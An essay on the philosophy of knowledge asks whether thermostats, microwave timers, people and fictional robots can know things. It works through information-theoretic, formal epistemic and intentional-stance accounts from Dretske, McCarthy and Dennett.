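# Does It Know? Ascribing Knowledge and Self-Knowledge to Thermostats, Microwaves, People and Fictional Robots

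## The question and the four cases

People say that a thermostat knows the room is cold, and that a microwave knows there are 37 seconds left. They say similar things about dogs, automatic doors and the robots in novels. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what it takes for a person to know something, and since at least the 1970s computer scientists have had their own reasons to ask about machines. What would make one of these claims about knowledge true, and not just useful?

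Hannon, in *Knowledge, Concept of*, counts "know" among the ten most common verbs in English and reports a claim by linguists that every human language has an equivalent. A verb used that much will also be used loosely, so we can learn little from the word itself. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gave examples, including an automatic door that knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and an adding machine that knows how to add and subtract but not divide. He thought nothing followed from such sentences. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, thought some of them were correct, namely those that convey the same information about the machine as they would about a person. Both men knew how a thermostat works, and more engineering would not have settled their disagreement, which was about what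 the mental words require.

### How each case works

Someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees. It switches the heating on when the air at its sensor falls to 19, and off when the air reaches 21. In between it leaves the heating as it was. Without that gap the heater would flick on and off until the switch wore out, which is the reason that *Operation of the Control Loop*, a set of teaching notes, gives for building one in. (Two degrees is generous. Another set of notes, *Relay Control*, puts the usual margin in home heating at half a degree to one degree Fahrenheit either side of the setting.)

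Because of the gap, the heating may be on or off at exactly 20 degrees. It is on if the room got down to 19 more recently than it got up to 21, so it can still be on when the room is above 20. Anyone who takes the glowing light as a sign that the thermostat knows it's cold will therefore be wrong for part of every cycle.

A microwave counts down the cooking time. *Touch keyboard system for digital logic control* (Fosnough and Bennett, 1977), a patent, describes a typical arrangement. The cook keys in a time, and the control copies that number into a timer. The control also counts the cycles of the mains current, 60 per second in the United States. One digit resets every ten cycles and sends a carry to a second digit, which resets every six carries, so the second digit produces one pulse per second. Each pulse lowers the timer by one. When the timer reaches zero, a signal cuts the power to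 the magnetron, the tube that produces the microwaves. The "37" on the display is the number then in the timer. It is an internal state of the oven, meaning its condition at a given moment, considered apart from the kitchen around it.

That number stands for the cooking time left. To get the elapsed time, something would have to store the starting number and subtract the current one from it. The timer also helps make its own reading true, because it ends the cooking when it reaches zero. If somebody opens the door before then, a switch cuts the power whatever the number is. A wall clock, by contrast, has no influence on when noon arrives.

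The oven registers very little else. *Design Microwave Oven Using S08PT Family* (Lui and Lun, 2012) describes a later design with inputs from the keys, a knob, the door switch and the mains supply. None of these registers food, so an oven counts down from 37 whether or not it is empty.

Strictly speaking, it doesn't register seconds either, only pulses, and their frequency can drift. Between mid-January and early March 2018, a dispute between Serbia and Kosovo caused the average frequency of the continental European grid to fall from 50 Hz to about 49.996. According to ENTSO-E's *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System* (2018), clocks that keep time by the mains, including oven clocks, fell nearly six minutes behind. Swissgrid (2018), the Swiss grid operator, listed oven timers among the affected devices, and National Geographic's *Why European Clocks Are Running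 6 Minutes Late* (2018) raised the prospect of overcooked food. That is hard to believe for a short countdown. The shortfall of 80 parts per million adds up to minutes over seven weeks but lengthens a 37-second countdown by about three thousandths of a second, so counting pulses still worked very well for heating food, even though it had become a poor way to tell the time of day.

The person in the third case is standing in the same kitchen with no watch and no view of the display. When asked how long the soup has been in, they say "about a minute and a half". They may be wrong, but they can explain why they think so, admit that they are unsure, and add that the kitchen is freezing. Nearly everyone agrees that people know things, so this case can be used to check proposed tests. If a test implies that the person never knows anything, the test is probably at fault.

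The fourth case is a robot in a story, which might include the line "The robot in the cellar knew that it had been switched off for a year." There is no timer to inspect. Whatever is true of this robot is true in the fiction, meaning that the story states or implies it. Stories imply much that they don't state. Searle gives the example of a man whose hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and who storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers conclude at once that he didn't eat it, though the story never states this. Similarly, dust on the robot's casing might establish how long it has stood there. But if the author never decided whether the robot counted pulses or saw a calendar, there may be no fact about which it did, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a real thermostat.

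### What the word "know" asks for

One kind of knowledge is knowing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from knowing a person and from knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, but notes that philosophers dispute how knowing-how is related to the other kinds. Searle's adding machine "knows how" to add, but it is a further claim that it also knows that seven and five make twelve. The sentences about thermostats and microwaves are claims that the device knows that p, where p is some statement about the world.

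Knowing that p requires p to be true. Someone can say "Mara believes that it is raining" and add that she is mistaken, but saying "Mara knows that it is raining" commits the speaker to its being true that it is raining. Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* draws this contrast. If an oven that counts 60 pulses as a second runs on a 50 Hz supply, about 44 seconds remain when its display reads 37. The oven therefore does not know that 37 seconds are left, whatever one thinks about the minds of ovens. Hazlett has argued from remarks like "everyone knew Clinton would win" that "know" does not guarantee truth. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) treat such remarks as exaggeration, and their reading seems better, since speakers tend to retreat to "well, they thought they knew" when pressed.

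True belief isn't enough for knowledge. The encyclopedia's example is William, who is sure for no reason that a coin will land tails and happens to guess right. The traditional remedy is to require justification too, but even a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who mistake a mirage for water and, when they reach the spot, find real water under a rock. They had a reason to believe water was there, but they were right only by luck. Epistemologists have proposed many repairs since Edmund Gettier revived the problem in 1963, and none is generally accepted.

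In everyday talk, people often use "know" less strictly. When we ask how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we count those who say "Vienna", whatever their grounds. Some philosophers accept a weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief. That standard would be easier for machines to meet, but a microwave would still need a belief.

Bricker, in *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)*, argues against the common view that knowledge is belief plus some conditions outside the mind. Part of his evidence is an experiment by Phillips and colleagues, whose participants read short scenarios and judged statements about what a character knew or believed. They judged statements about knowledge faster, which would be odd if they first had to decide what the character believed. Bricker concedes that the reaction-time and brain-recording evidence covers only simple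 perceptual knowledge. He also needs a separate argument to get from how people judge knowledge to what knowledge is, and he tries to supply one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a test for knowledge in machines must start with belief.

Knowledge also differs from stored information. A railway timetable holds departure times, but few people would say it knows them. McCarthy, however, was willing to allow books "a passive form of knowledge". The philosopher Edward Craig distinguishes informants from mere sources of information and ties the concept of knowledge to informants. On his view, a thing that has no belief on a matter can at best be a source, and the microwave's display looks very much like one.

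Much of what follows relies on two narrower notions. A state carries the information that p if, in the relevant conditions, the thing would not be in that state unless p. A belief-like state is an internal state that stands for how things are, can be wrong, and combines with a goal to guide behaviour. To be wrong, a state must stand for something that is not so. An abnormal cause is not enough, because a state can have one without standing for anything.

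Self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own states, held as knowledge about oneself. I have it when I know that I am shivering or unsure, but not when I know only that the kitchen is cold. Lui and Lun's oven shows "OPEn" when its door is open, and the door is part of the oven. Yet the same circuit could monitor the garage door with no change except a longer wire, which is some reason to doubt that the oven holds the information as information about itself.

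An as-if ascription applies a mental word to a thing for convenience, without claiming that the thing has the mental state. Engineers often do this. In their advice on filtering what the user keys in, for example, Lui and Lun write that "the firmware needs to understand the current situation" before it acts. Searle argues that we use mental words for tools because they extend our purposes. That seems right about many cases, but the fact that people often speak loosely doesn't show that they always do, and McCarthy argues that some of these ascriptions are more than loose talk.

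Last, experience means that there is something it is like to be in a state. The person feels the cold in the kitchen, but most people would say that a temperature sensor responding to the same cold feels nothing.

### One question that is really five

Go back to the microwave with 37 on its display. "Does it know there are 37 seconds left?" could be asking any of these:

1. Does the number carry the information that 37 seconds are left?
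2. Is the number belief-like, so that it stands for the time remaining and can be wrong about it?
3. Does the oven grasp what "37 seconds" means, and does it have anything to support the claim?
4. Does it know, about itself, that it is the thing that is running and will stop?
5. Is there anything it is like to be the oven as it counts?

If the power supply is sound and the door is shut, the answer to the first question is yes. The second is open to argument. Hardly anyone would say yes to the third, and the last two look even more doubtful. Someone who says the oven knows and someone who says it doesn't may therefore agree on all the facts about the oven but be answering different questions. McCarthy recommended a similar division. He wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time because present machines have only a few of them, and which ones they have varies from machine to machine.

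The answers can differ from each other for people as well. Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who takes a history quiz convinced that he doesn't know when Queen Elizabeth died. He correctly answers 1603 and gets many of the other questions right, so he evidently once learned the dates and retained them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that he believes it without realising, or that he lacks the grounds that knowledge requires. On any of these accounts, Albert's answer depends on what he once learned, and he is a poor judge of what is in his own mind.

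The five tests have a natural order, because critics of each one propose the next to exclude something it admitted. Information comes first as the weakest requirement, and it is too weak alone: a tree's rings carry information about its age, but no one thinks the tree knows how old it is. Requiring a belief-like state excludes the tree but may admit the thermostat, which McCarthy and the philosopher Daniel Dennett both accept. Those who find that absurd also require a grasp of what the state is about and reasons behind it. The passing of time is a good case for trying these three requirements together, since the oven counts pulses down to zero while the person has to judge without a clock how long it has been. It also leads to self-knowledge, because "how long has the soup been in?" easily becomes "how long have I been running?", and a thing might answer the first question competently without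 any concept of itself. Experience comes next, for those who suspect that a machine could report accurately on its own workings without experiencing anything. The robot in the cellar comes last because a reader can apply all five tests to the story but cannot inspect the robot to check the answers.

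## Does its state carry the information?

The weakest of the five tests concerns only how a thing's state depends on the facts, not belief, reasons or experience. In 1973, the philosopher David Armstrong compared some human knowledge to the reading of a good thermometer. Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised a theory of information he had published two years earlier. Computer scientists later gave a formal definition of what a system knows, and they counted everything that passed the test as a knower. Armstrong and Dretske also required a belief, which is easy to overlook because both often wrote about thermometers.

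### The good thermometer

In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, Armstrong addresses a regress. People often know one thing because they inferred it from another, but then they must know that other thing too, and they may have inferred it from something else. Unless this chain is endless or circular, it stops at something they know without inference. For example, someone who sees that the soup is boiling believes it without inferring it. Armstrong has to explain what makes such a belief knowledge rather than just a true belief.

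He answered that the belief relates to the boiling soup as a good thermometer's reading relates to the temperature. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right whenever the room happens to be at 20, whereas a good one is right because, by the laws of nature, an instrument of that kind in those surroundings would not show 20 unless it was 20. William, who guessed that the coin would land tails, is like the stuck thermometer, and so are Dharmottara's travellers, who would have believed there was water even if there had been none under the rock.

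In this comparison, the thermometer's reading corresponds to the belief. Armstrong was explaining what a true belief needs to count as knowledge. A thermometer has no beliefs, so his explanation does not support the claim that the thermometer itself knows.

The phrase "in those surroundings" is hard to define. Most thermometers are accurate indoors but not in direct sunlight, so we have to specify the conditions in which they are reliable. But if we can specify them as narrowly as we like, we could choose "in a room at 20 degrees", where the stuck thermometer is always right. We have to rule out some descriptions, and it is hard to say which without relying on our sense of when someone knows.

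### Why Dretske wanted certainty

Dretske starts from probabilities. Take a signal, such as the position of the needle on a fuel gauge, and let F be some condition at its source, such as there being petrol in the tank. Let k be whatever the person reading the gauge already knows about the possibilities. The signal carries the information that F if and only if

P(F | signal and k) = 1, but P(F | k) < 1.

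In words: with the signal F is certain, and without it F was not.

A state can carry the information that F only if F is true. A gauge that shows petrol in an empty tank does not carry the information that there is petrol. The connection between the state and F must also be lawful. Suppose Dretske's thermometer reads 72°F, and his room and yours are both at 72°F. The reading carries information only about his room, because it would have been the same if yours had been freezing.

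A threshold below 1 causes problems, even if 0.95 would do for most purposes. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that the room is cold and 0.91 probable that the window is open would carry both pieces of information. But it might not carry the information that the room is cold and the window is open, since the probability of both together could be below 0.9 (about 0.83 if they are independent). Copying causes a similar problem. If a copy makes the original 0.91 probable, and a second copy does the same for the first, the second copy can fail to carry the information in the original even though each step met the threshold. Dretske also thinks that any lower threshold would be arbitrary. When someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you do not know that it is red just from knowing what was in the bag, and replacing one white ball with a red one,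 which raises the probability to 0.95, would hardly change that.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought that requiring a probability of 1 was a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. An obvious objection is that nothing ever reaches 1, since springs weaken, wires corrode, and someone could have moved the needle. Dretske replies that we treat such things, which he calls channel conditions, as fixed whenever we work out what an instrument conveys, just as we ignore the air molecules when we call a refrigerator empty.

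This saves the requirement and removes the need to choose a threshold, but someone still has to choose which possibilities to ignore. Dretske admits that this choice is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, and he thinks our ordinary concept of knowledge is loose in the same way. That seems right, since people who read a wall thermometer don't feel obliged to rule out a prank first.

It also means that a gauge's reading can't carry the information that the gauge is working. If the room is at 72°F, then it is not at 50°F with the needle jammed at 72. But we have already given the jammed needle a probability of zero, so the second fact was certain before anyone looked, and the reading carries no information about it. A signal can therefore carry one piece of information without carrying everything that follows from it.

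We also have to choose how much of an instrument's behaviour to count. Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, imagines eight employees who pick one of themselves at random for an unpleasant job and send the name to their employer. Choosing one of eight equally likely people generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. But Barbara is in poor health, so the group has agreed to write "Herman" if she is chosen. A memo naming Herman therefore leaves one bit unsettled, because either he or Barbara could have been chosen. A quarter of all memos will name him, so the channel transmits an average of 2.75 bits.

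Suppose the memo reads "Nancy". It would not read that way unless the group had picked Nancy, so the employer can learn who it was if we consider only this memo. If we consider the whole channel, the employer is trusting a source that sometimes misleads, and can't tell when it does. Dretske took the first view in 1981 but leaves the question open in the later essay. There he raises the same doubt about a meter that is accurate below 100 and erratic above it. The meter reads 84, but its user would have believed a reading of 104 just as readily. A thermostat whose sensor sticks only in hot weather is a similar case in January, when the sensor works.

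None of this means that the thermometer knows anything, because Dretske defines knowledge as belief that information causes or sustains. Suppose a friend has promised to knock three times, pause, and knock three times more. If you believe your friend has arrived because you heard that pattern, you know it. But if any knock would have convinced you, and someone else could have been knocking, you don't know, even though you are right. Dretske's definition requires no further reasons or evidence, which suited him because he wanted to allow that frogs and dogs can know things.

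Dretske gives two reasons why carrying information falls short of belief. First, a person can believe that a room is warm when it isn't, but a signal can carry the information that it is warm only if it is. Second, a person can believe that there is water in a glass without believing that there is oxygen in it. A signal that carries the information that there is water also carries the information that there is oxygen, because water contains oxygen by a law of nature. On his account, believing something means singling out one piece of information and dropping the rest, which a device that merely passes on everything it receives does not do.

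A person's experience can also carry information that the person doesn't know. If you glance at 28 people in a well-lit room, with none of them hidden, your visual experience contains the information that there are 28. But unless you count them, you don't believe that there are 28, so you don't know it.

Fetzer (1991), in *Epistemology and Cognition*, reports William Edward Morris's objection that there is still a gap between a belief caused by information and knowledge. Morris argues that only a theory of justification can close this gap, but Dretske's theory was meant to do without one.

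### Every situation that fits the state

Computer scientists defined knowledge without requiring belief. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, studied networks of computers whose messages may get lost, and Stanley Rosenschein studied robots. In both fields, a designer needs to work out what information a machine has about the rest of the world. They came to say that a machine knows p when p is true in every situation compatible with its internal state. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* treats this as the standard definition and credits it to a 1995 book by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi.

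The formal version starts with runs. A run is one complete history of the system, and a point (r, m) is the moment m in the run r. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016), the condition of the whole system at a moment is its global state, and the part that captures an agent's own information is that agent's local state. Two points are indistinguishable for agent i, written (r, m) ~ᵢ (r′, m′), if i has the same local state at both. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) then defines knowledge along these lines:

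Kᵢφ holds at (r, m) if and only if φ holds at every point (r′, m′) in R such that (r, m) ~ᵢ (r′, m′).

Here Kᵢφ means "i knows that φ", and R is the set of runs (histories) that the designer treats as possible. A machine knows that φ if and only if φ is true at every moment in these runs when the machine is in exactly its present state. Anything it knows is therefore true, because the present moment is one of those moments.

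This is close to Dretske's idea. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) translates his probabilities into a logic of possibilities. Where Dretske requires a claim to be certain given the signal, the logic requires, roughly, that the claim be true in every relevant alternative in which the signal occurs. The designer does by choosing R what Dretske does by fixing the channel conditions.

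### Working the thermostat and the microwave

The thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If its state is the position of its switch, then when the heating is on, all it knows about the present temperature is that it is below 21, because the switch can be on at any temperature below that. If "the room is cold" means that the room is colder than the setting of 20, the thermostat never knows that the room is cold, even at 5 degrees, because its switch could be in the same position at 20.5. It does know which of its two limits the room reached last.

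In an older mechanical thermostat, the sensor is a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so it bends as the temperature changes. If the strip's bend counts as the thermostat's state, the thermostat knows the temperature to within a fraction of a degree, and at 5 degrees it certainly knows that the room is colder than 20. This is the same device as before, but we are now counting a different part of it as its state.

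*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* suggests, as a rule of thumb for this choice, that the local state should consist of the information an agent may use in deciding what to do. That favours the switch, since the strip keeps bending between 19 and 21 degrees without changing the heating. But the strip throws the switch at 19 and 21, so someone could reasonably include in the state whether the strip is at or beyond either of those points. The thermostat would then know at 5 degrees that the room is no warmer than 19, and would lose this knowledge at 19.5 with the heating still on. There seems to be no single right answer, so a claim about what the thermostat knows is incomplete until somebody specifies the state.

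A cook keys 90 seconds into a microwave. When the display shows 37, the oven has heated the soup for 53 seconds. If the oven's state is just the number in the timer, it doesn't know this, because the timer also reaches 37 after 23 seconds if the cook keys in one minute, and after nine minutes and 23 seconds if the cook keys in ten. A cook who remembers entering 90 can work out the 53. Dretske's k stands for this kind of prior knowledge, and because of it the display carries information for the cook that it doesn't carry for a guest who has just walked in.

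If the oven also stores the 90, it does know that it has heated for 53 seconds. But suppose the cook opened the door halfway through to stir the soup and left it open for 40 seconds, while the timer paused. It is now 93 seconds since the cook pressed start, but the timer holds 37 and the door is closed again, so the oven is in the same state as it would be without the interruption. The oven tracks heating time, not elapsed time, so the claim that it knows how long it has been running is correct only if "running" means heating.

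The display shows 37 for a full second, while the time remaining falls from 37 seconds to 36, so it gives the time only to within a second. Fosnough and Bennett's control has digits that count mains cycles, which would narrow this down to a sixtieth of a second. The cook may also open the door again, so the oven knows only that 37 more seconds of heating will bring the timer to zero, not that it will stop 37 seconds from now.

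A switched-off robot is like the oven with its door open. If its clock stops too, it restarts in the same state after a year as after an afternoon. It can then know that a year has passed only if something else in it has changed, such as the charge in a battery. Dust on the casing would help an observer, but the robot can't use it until it looks. If we counted the casing as part of the robot's state, the robot would know about the year before looking at anything, which suggests that this definition of its state includes too much.

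### When the mains runs slow

These calculations assume the mains keeps to its proper frequency. During the grid disturbance of early 2018 it averaged 49.996 Hz instead of 50, so a clock that counts 50 cycles as a second lost about 6.9 seconds a day (0.004/50 of 86,400 seconds). Over 50 days that comes to 5 minutes and 46 seconds, which agrees with the delay ENTSO-E reported.

In early March, an oven clock could show 12:00 when it was nearly 12:06. The clock was working properly, having counted every cycle, and was in the same state it would have been in at noon on a grid running at the correct frequency. According to National Geographic, the British Isles, Norway and Sweden were unaffected because their links to the continental grid are weaker. Identical ovens in London and Paris could therefore be in the same state while only the one in London carried the information that it was noon.

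Whether the clock in Paris knew the time in December, when it was right, depends on which runs R contains. If R contains only runs in which the mains stays at 50 Hz, the clock knew the time, but the definition fails in March because the actual history is not in R. If R also includes slow runs, then even in December the clock knew at most that it was within some minutes of noon. Most people would say that the clock was fine in December and wrong in March. Dretske would agree, since he would treat a steady frequency as a channel condition that did not hold for several weeks.

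*Europe's clocks 'back on time' after electricity grid fixed (Update)* (2018) reports that by April the operators had made up the shortfall and the clocks were right again. ENTSO-E had warned that anyone who corrected a clock by hand in the meantime would have to reset it after the grid recovered. At noon after the recovery, an oven clock that nobody had touched would show 12:00, while an identical one that had been corrected by hand could show 12:06. The untouched clock would have gone wrong and become right again without any change in how it worked.

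### Trees, rocks and theorems

If carrying information were enough for knowledge, many ordinary objects would know things. Dretske points out that the twenty rings in a stump carry the information that the tree is twenty years old. A rock that is still warm after sunset carries the information that the sun shone on it, provided nobody lit a fire nearby. If the rings and the warmth count as local states, then on the formal definition the stump knows its age and the rock knows that the day was sunny. Dretske avoids this by requiring belief, and he adds that knowledge, unlike information, requires conscious beings.

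The formal definition also credits people with too much knowledge. If a person's state includes the condition of the whole body, then by this definition everybody knows their own blood sugar level without testing it. Restricting the state to the brain would remove some of these cases, but not the case of the 28 people in the room.

Worse, the formal knower knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If φ is true at every point on the list, so is everything that follows from φ. A thermostat that knows the room is below 21 therefore also knows it is below 22, which is harmless. But mathematical truths hold at every point in every run, so the thermostat also knows all of them, including those nobody has proved. By the same reasoning, any beginner who has learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. On Dretske's definition, by contrast, signals carry no information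 about theorems, because theorems were already certain.

By the definition, the thermostat also knows whenever it doesn't know something, which most people don't, even though its switch has only two positions. Suppose the switch is on and the thermostat doesn't know whether the room is below 20, because some points on its list are below 20 and others aren't. It has the same list at each of those points, so at each of them it is true that the thermostat doesn't know. It therefore knows that it doesn't know.

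One reply is that the definition is a tool for designers, who don't need a theory of the human mind. For example, a sender may have to get a single bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver over a line that sometimes loses messages. The designer can begin with the instruction "keep sending until you know that the receiver has the bit", without deciding how the sender will find out. By the definition, the sender knows this when it is in a state that, in every possible run, it reaches only after the bit has arrived. If the receiver acknowledges the bit only after getting it, these are the states in which the sender has received an acknowledgement. The designer can then replace "know" with a test for the acknowledgement, which gives a program the machine can run.

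*A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* describes a process whose own state is enough to determine whether x = 0. For this process, a program that tests whether it knows that x = 0 reduces to an ordinary program that tests whether x = 0. But what a machine knows depends on all the runs that could have happened, so watching a single run won't generally show whether the machine is following an instruction like the sender's.

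The definition also helps in designing Rosenschein's robots. Suppose that one of a robot's wires is live exactly when there is a wall within a metre ahead. By the definition, the robot knows that the wall is there when the wire is live, even if it contains no sentence to that effect. If the live wire also stops the motors, and the robot can brake in less than a metre, the designer can prove that it will stop before hitting the wall.

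For these purposes it does no harm if the sender also "knows" every theorem of arithmetic, because nobody will ask it about them. This reply is a good defence of the definition as engineering, but it doesn't show that the definition captures what people mean when they say someone knows something. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* modifies the definition for the human operators.

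Another way out is to require that carrying the information be the state's function. The strip in a thermostat meets this condition because someone put it there to bend with the temperature, while the rings in a stump and the warmth of a rock do not. The condition also excludes theorems, since tracking arithmetic is not the strip's function. But a printed railway timetable and a wall thermometer also have the function of carrying information, and it is no more natural to say that they know things.

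If we require instead that the thing use the information to guide what it does, the thermostat and the oven pass, but the timetable and the wall thermometer fail. "Use" must then mean more than having effects, because the warm rock melts the frost around it and would not have done so if the sun hadn't shone. Unlike the rock's effect on the frost, the thermostat's response serves a purpose, which is to keep the room near a set temperature.

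## Does it have anything like a belief?

When people say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, they usually mean that its state not only carries information about the temperature but also stands for how the room is, might be mistaken, and leads the thermostat to do something about it. McCarthy and Dennett thought that a thermostat comes close enough to this for us to speak of beliefs. Searle thought the idea discredited any theory that led to it. Jonathan Bennett and Dretske each proposed a condition for having beliefs that ordinary thermostats fail.

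### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy asked whether a sentence like "the thermostat believes the room is too cold" is legitimate and whether it is useful. He considered such an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought the thermostat sentence was legitimate but not very useful, since anyone can understand a thermostat by looking at how it works. He used the example anyway because it is simple enough for us to see everything the ascription involves, and partly, he admitted, to provoke people who regarded such talk as sloppy thinking.

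Ascribing beliefs is more useful when a machine is too complicated to follow in detail. One of McCarthy's examples is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it doesn't run someone's job, an engineer might guess that the system believes the user has used up his quota, or believes he has just had a turn, and can often test such guesses without knowing much about the code. Simulating the whole system instead would require knowing its exact current state, which is usually hard to observe, and the simulation might run a billion times too slowly.

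McCarthy doubted that we could derive a machine's beliefs from its construction and surroundings using any general formula. He proposed assigning the machine a complete set of beliefs and then judging the assignment as a whole. In his notation, B(s, p) is true when, under the assignment, the machine believes the sentence p while in state s. We write the sentences in whatever language suits us, and the machine need not contain anything like them.

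A good assignment, on his view, has several features:

- The beliefs are as consistent as possible, and they include the obvious consequences of some of the others.
- New beliefs come from observation, from messages, or by plausible reasoning from old ones, and they don't change too fast.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. The more of its behaviour we can explain this way, the better.
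- It is economical. If two assignments explain the machine's changes and outputs equally well, and one contains everything in the other and more besides, we should prefer the smaller.

Economy rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone. A stone doesn't change or behave, so ascribing beliefs to it wouldn't help explain anything.

McCarthy's thermostat has the same two-degree gap as the one described earlier. He credited it with one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. This assignment does well on his criteria. The beliefs don't conflict, because the thermostat holds only one at a time. They come from observation, and each leads the thermostat to do something that suits the goal, whether turning the heating on, turning it off or leaving it alone.

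Assigning three beliefs to the thermostat requires three states, but the switch has only two positions, so we have to count the position of the metal strip as part of the thermostat's state. At 19.5 degrees with the heating on, the thermostat then believes that the room is OK, and the heating is still running only because a few minutes ago the thermostat believed that the room was too cold.

McCarthy held that the thermostat has no further beliefs, whether about the weather or even about whether the heating is on. He also denied that it understands the concept "too cold". Nothing in the thermostat corresponds separately to the words "room" and "cold" in our sentence. He considered a slightly richer set of beliefs, with one about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He wasn't sure which version was better, but he preferred the richer one for discussing faults in the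 thermometer.

We learn little new about a single thermostat by ascribing beliefs to it. McCarthy thought we learn a bit more about thermostats in general, because they measure and record temperature in different ways, yet we can ascribe the same three beliefs to all of them.

### Dennett's route from the thermostat to the person

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from the ways we predict what things will do. We can use physics, which he calls the physical stance, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Often it is easier to assume that a thing will do what its designer meant it to do, which he calls the design stance. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside. If the clock breaks or somebody pumps it full of liquid helium, we have to go back to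 physics.

The intentional stance is a third strategy. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its purpose and its place in the world, and predict that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs. We usually credit it with the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will involve many true beliefs. For example, someone who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool is usually right that he is in a bar and that the stool is a yard away.

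Dennett finds that this strategy works well on people, and to some extent on clams, apple trees and thermostats. It even works on lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. Some of these ascriptions look serious and others only as-if, but Dennett thinks it hopeless to start by sorting them. He claims that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense.

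This strategy seems to work on everything. Dennett points out that even a lectern behaves just like a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He doesn't count the lectern as a believer, because we learn nothing new by treating it as one. We already knew it would stay put, and we picked its beliefs and desires to fit.

Dennett's thermostat starts out with about half a dozen beliefs, including one that McCarthy refused to ascribe to it, about whether the boiler is on. Dennett then takes most of this back. The same control, connected to a different sensor and output, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. We can say at most that it believes the A is too F, or too G, and that to make the A more F it should do K. The letters stand for temperature and heating only because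 of what we have attached to the device. Similarly, its state is about this particular boiler because wires connect the two.

The same argument applies to a microwave's timer. It subtracts one for every pulse and sends a signal at zero, so if it were connected differently, it could count the last 37 visitors into a museum. On its own, the number 37 means at most that there are 37 more to come of whatever triggers the pulses.

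Dennett then adds to the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. A control that looks for shivering people and buys fuel, for example, is no use for running a train. Eventually we can't think of any other setting in which it would work, and Dennett says that we then credit it with beliefs about heat and about this very room.

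McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking, which Dennett cites, helps to explain why. A long coded message almost never has two sensible solutions, though codebreakers don't prove that the one they find is unique. In notes on Searle, McCarthy (1986) wrote that a simple substitution cipher has only one solution once the message reaches about 20 letters. Writing to Dennett the same year, McCarthy (1986) argued that machines whose behaviour has two good interpretations are rare, and that any reasonably elaborate robot will have just one. The thermostat is more like a three-letter message, which could be "cat" or "dog" or almost anything else.

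Dennett says there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a thing that really represents the world around it. Even a person's beliefs can in principle be interpreted in more than one way. If someone secretly moved you to a duplicate Earth where the stuff called water had a different chemical make-up, you wouldn't notice, just as the thermostat wouldn't detect that it had been connected to a tank. But he adds that the difference in degree is so great that we learn very little about how a person works from understanding a thermostat.

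Dennett's series of gradual steps gives us good reason to think that some machine could have beliefs, and that we could not say exactly which addition gave it them. No single hair turns stubble into a beard either, but a man with one hair on his chin doesn't have a beard. Likewise, it doesn't follow from the series that the thermostat at its start already has a belief.

### A fact about the thermostat, or about us?

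A householder may find it easiest to predict a thermostat by treating it as wanting and believing things, while the engineer who built it has no need to. If having beliefs means being easier to predict this way, the thermostat would seem to have beliefs for the householder but not for the engineer. Dennett calls this result intolerable. He replies that we can choose whether to treat something as having beliefs and wants, which he calls adopting the intentional stance, but how well the stance works is an objective fact.

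Dennett defends this with a story adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do from the motions of particles. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone, but they don't see that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. Later, a woman answers her telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to buy wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. Dennett concludes that the Martians are missing a pattern that really exists in human behaviour, whether or not anyone looks for it.

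It's harder to say what they would miss in a thermostat. They might not notice that devices built very differently can do the same job, but the design stance is enough to see that, as it is with alarm clocks. Treating the thermostat as a believer also gives us few predictions, since it can do only two things. The story therefore supports Dennett's realism about people much better than his inclusion of thermostats among believers. He calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold our attention for more than a moment. In Philosophy Now he puts "wants" and "belief" in quotation marks when he describes the thermostat, though he does the same with "knows" for a chess computer.

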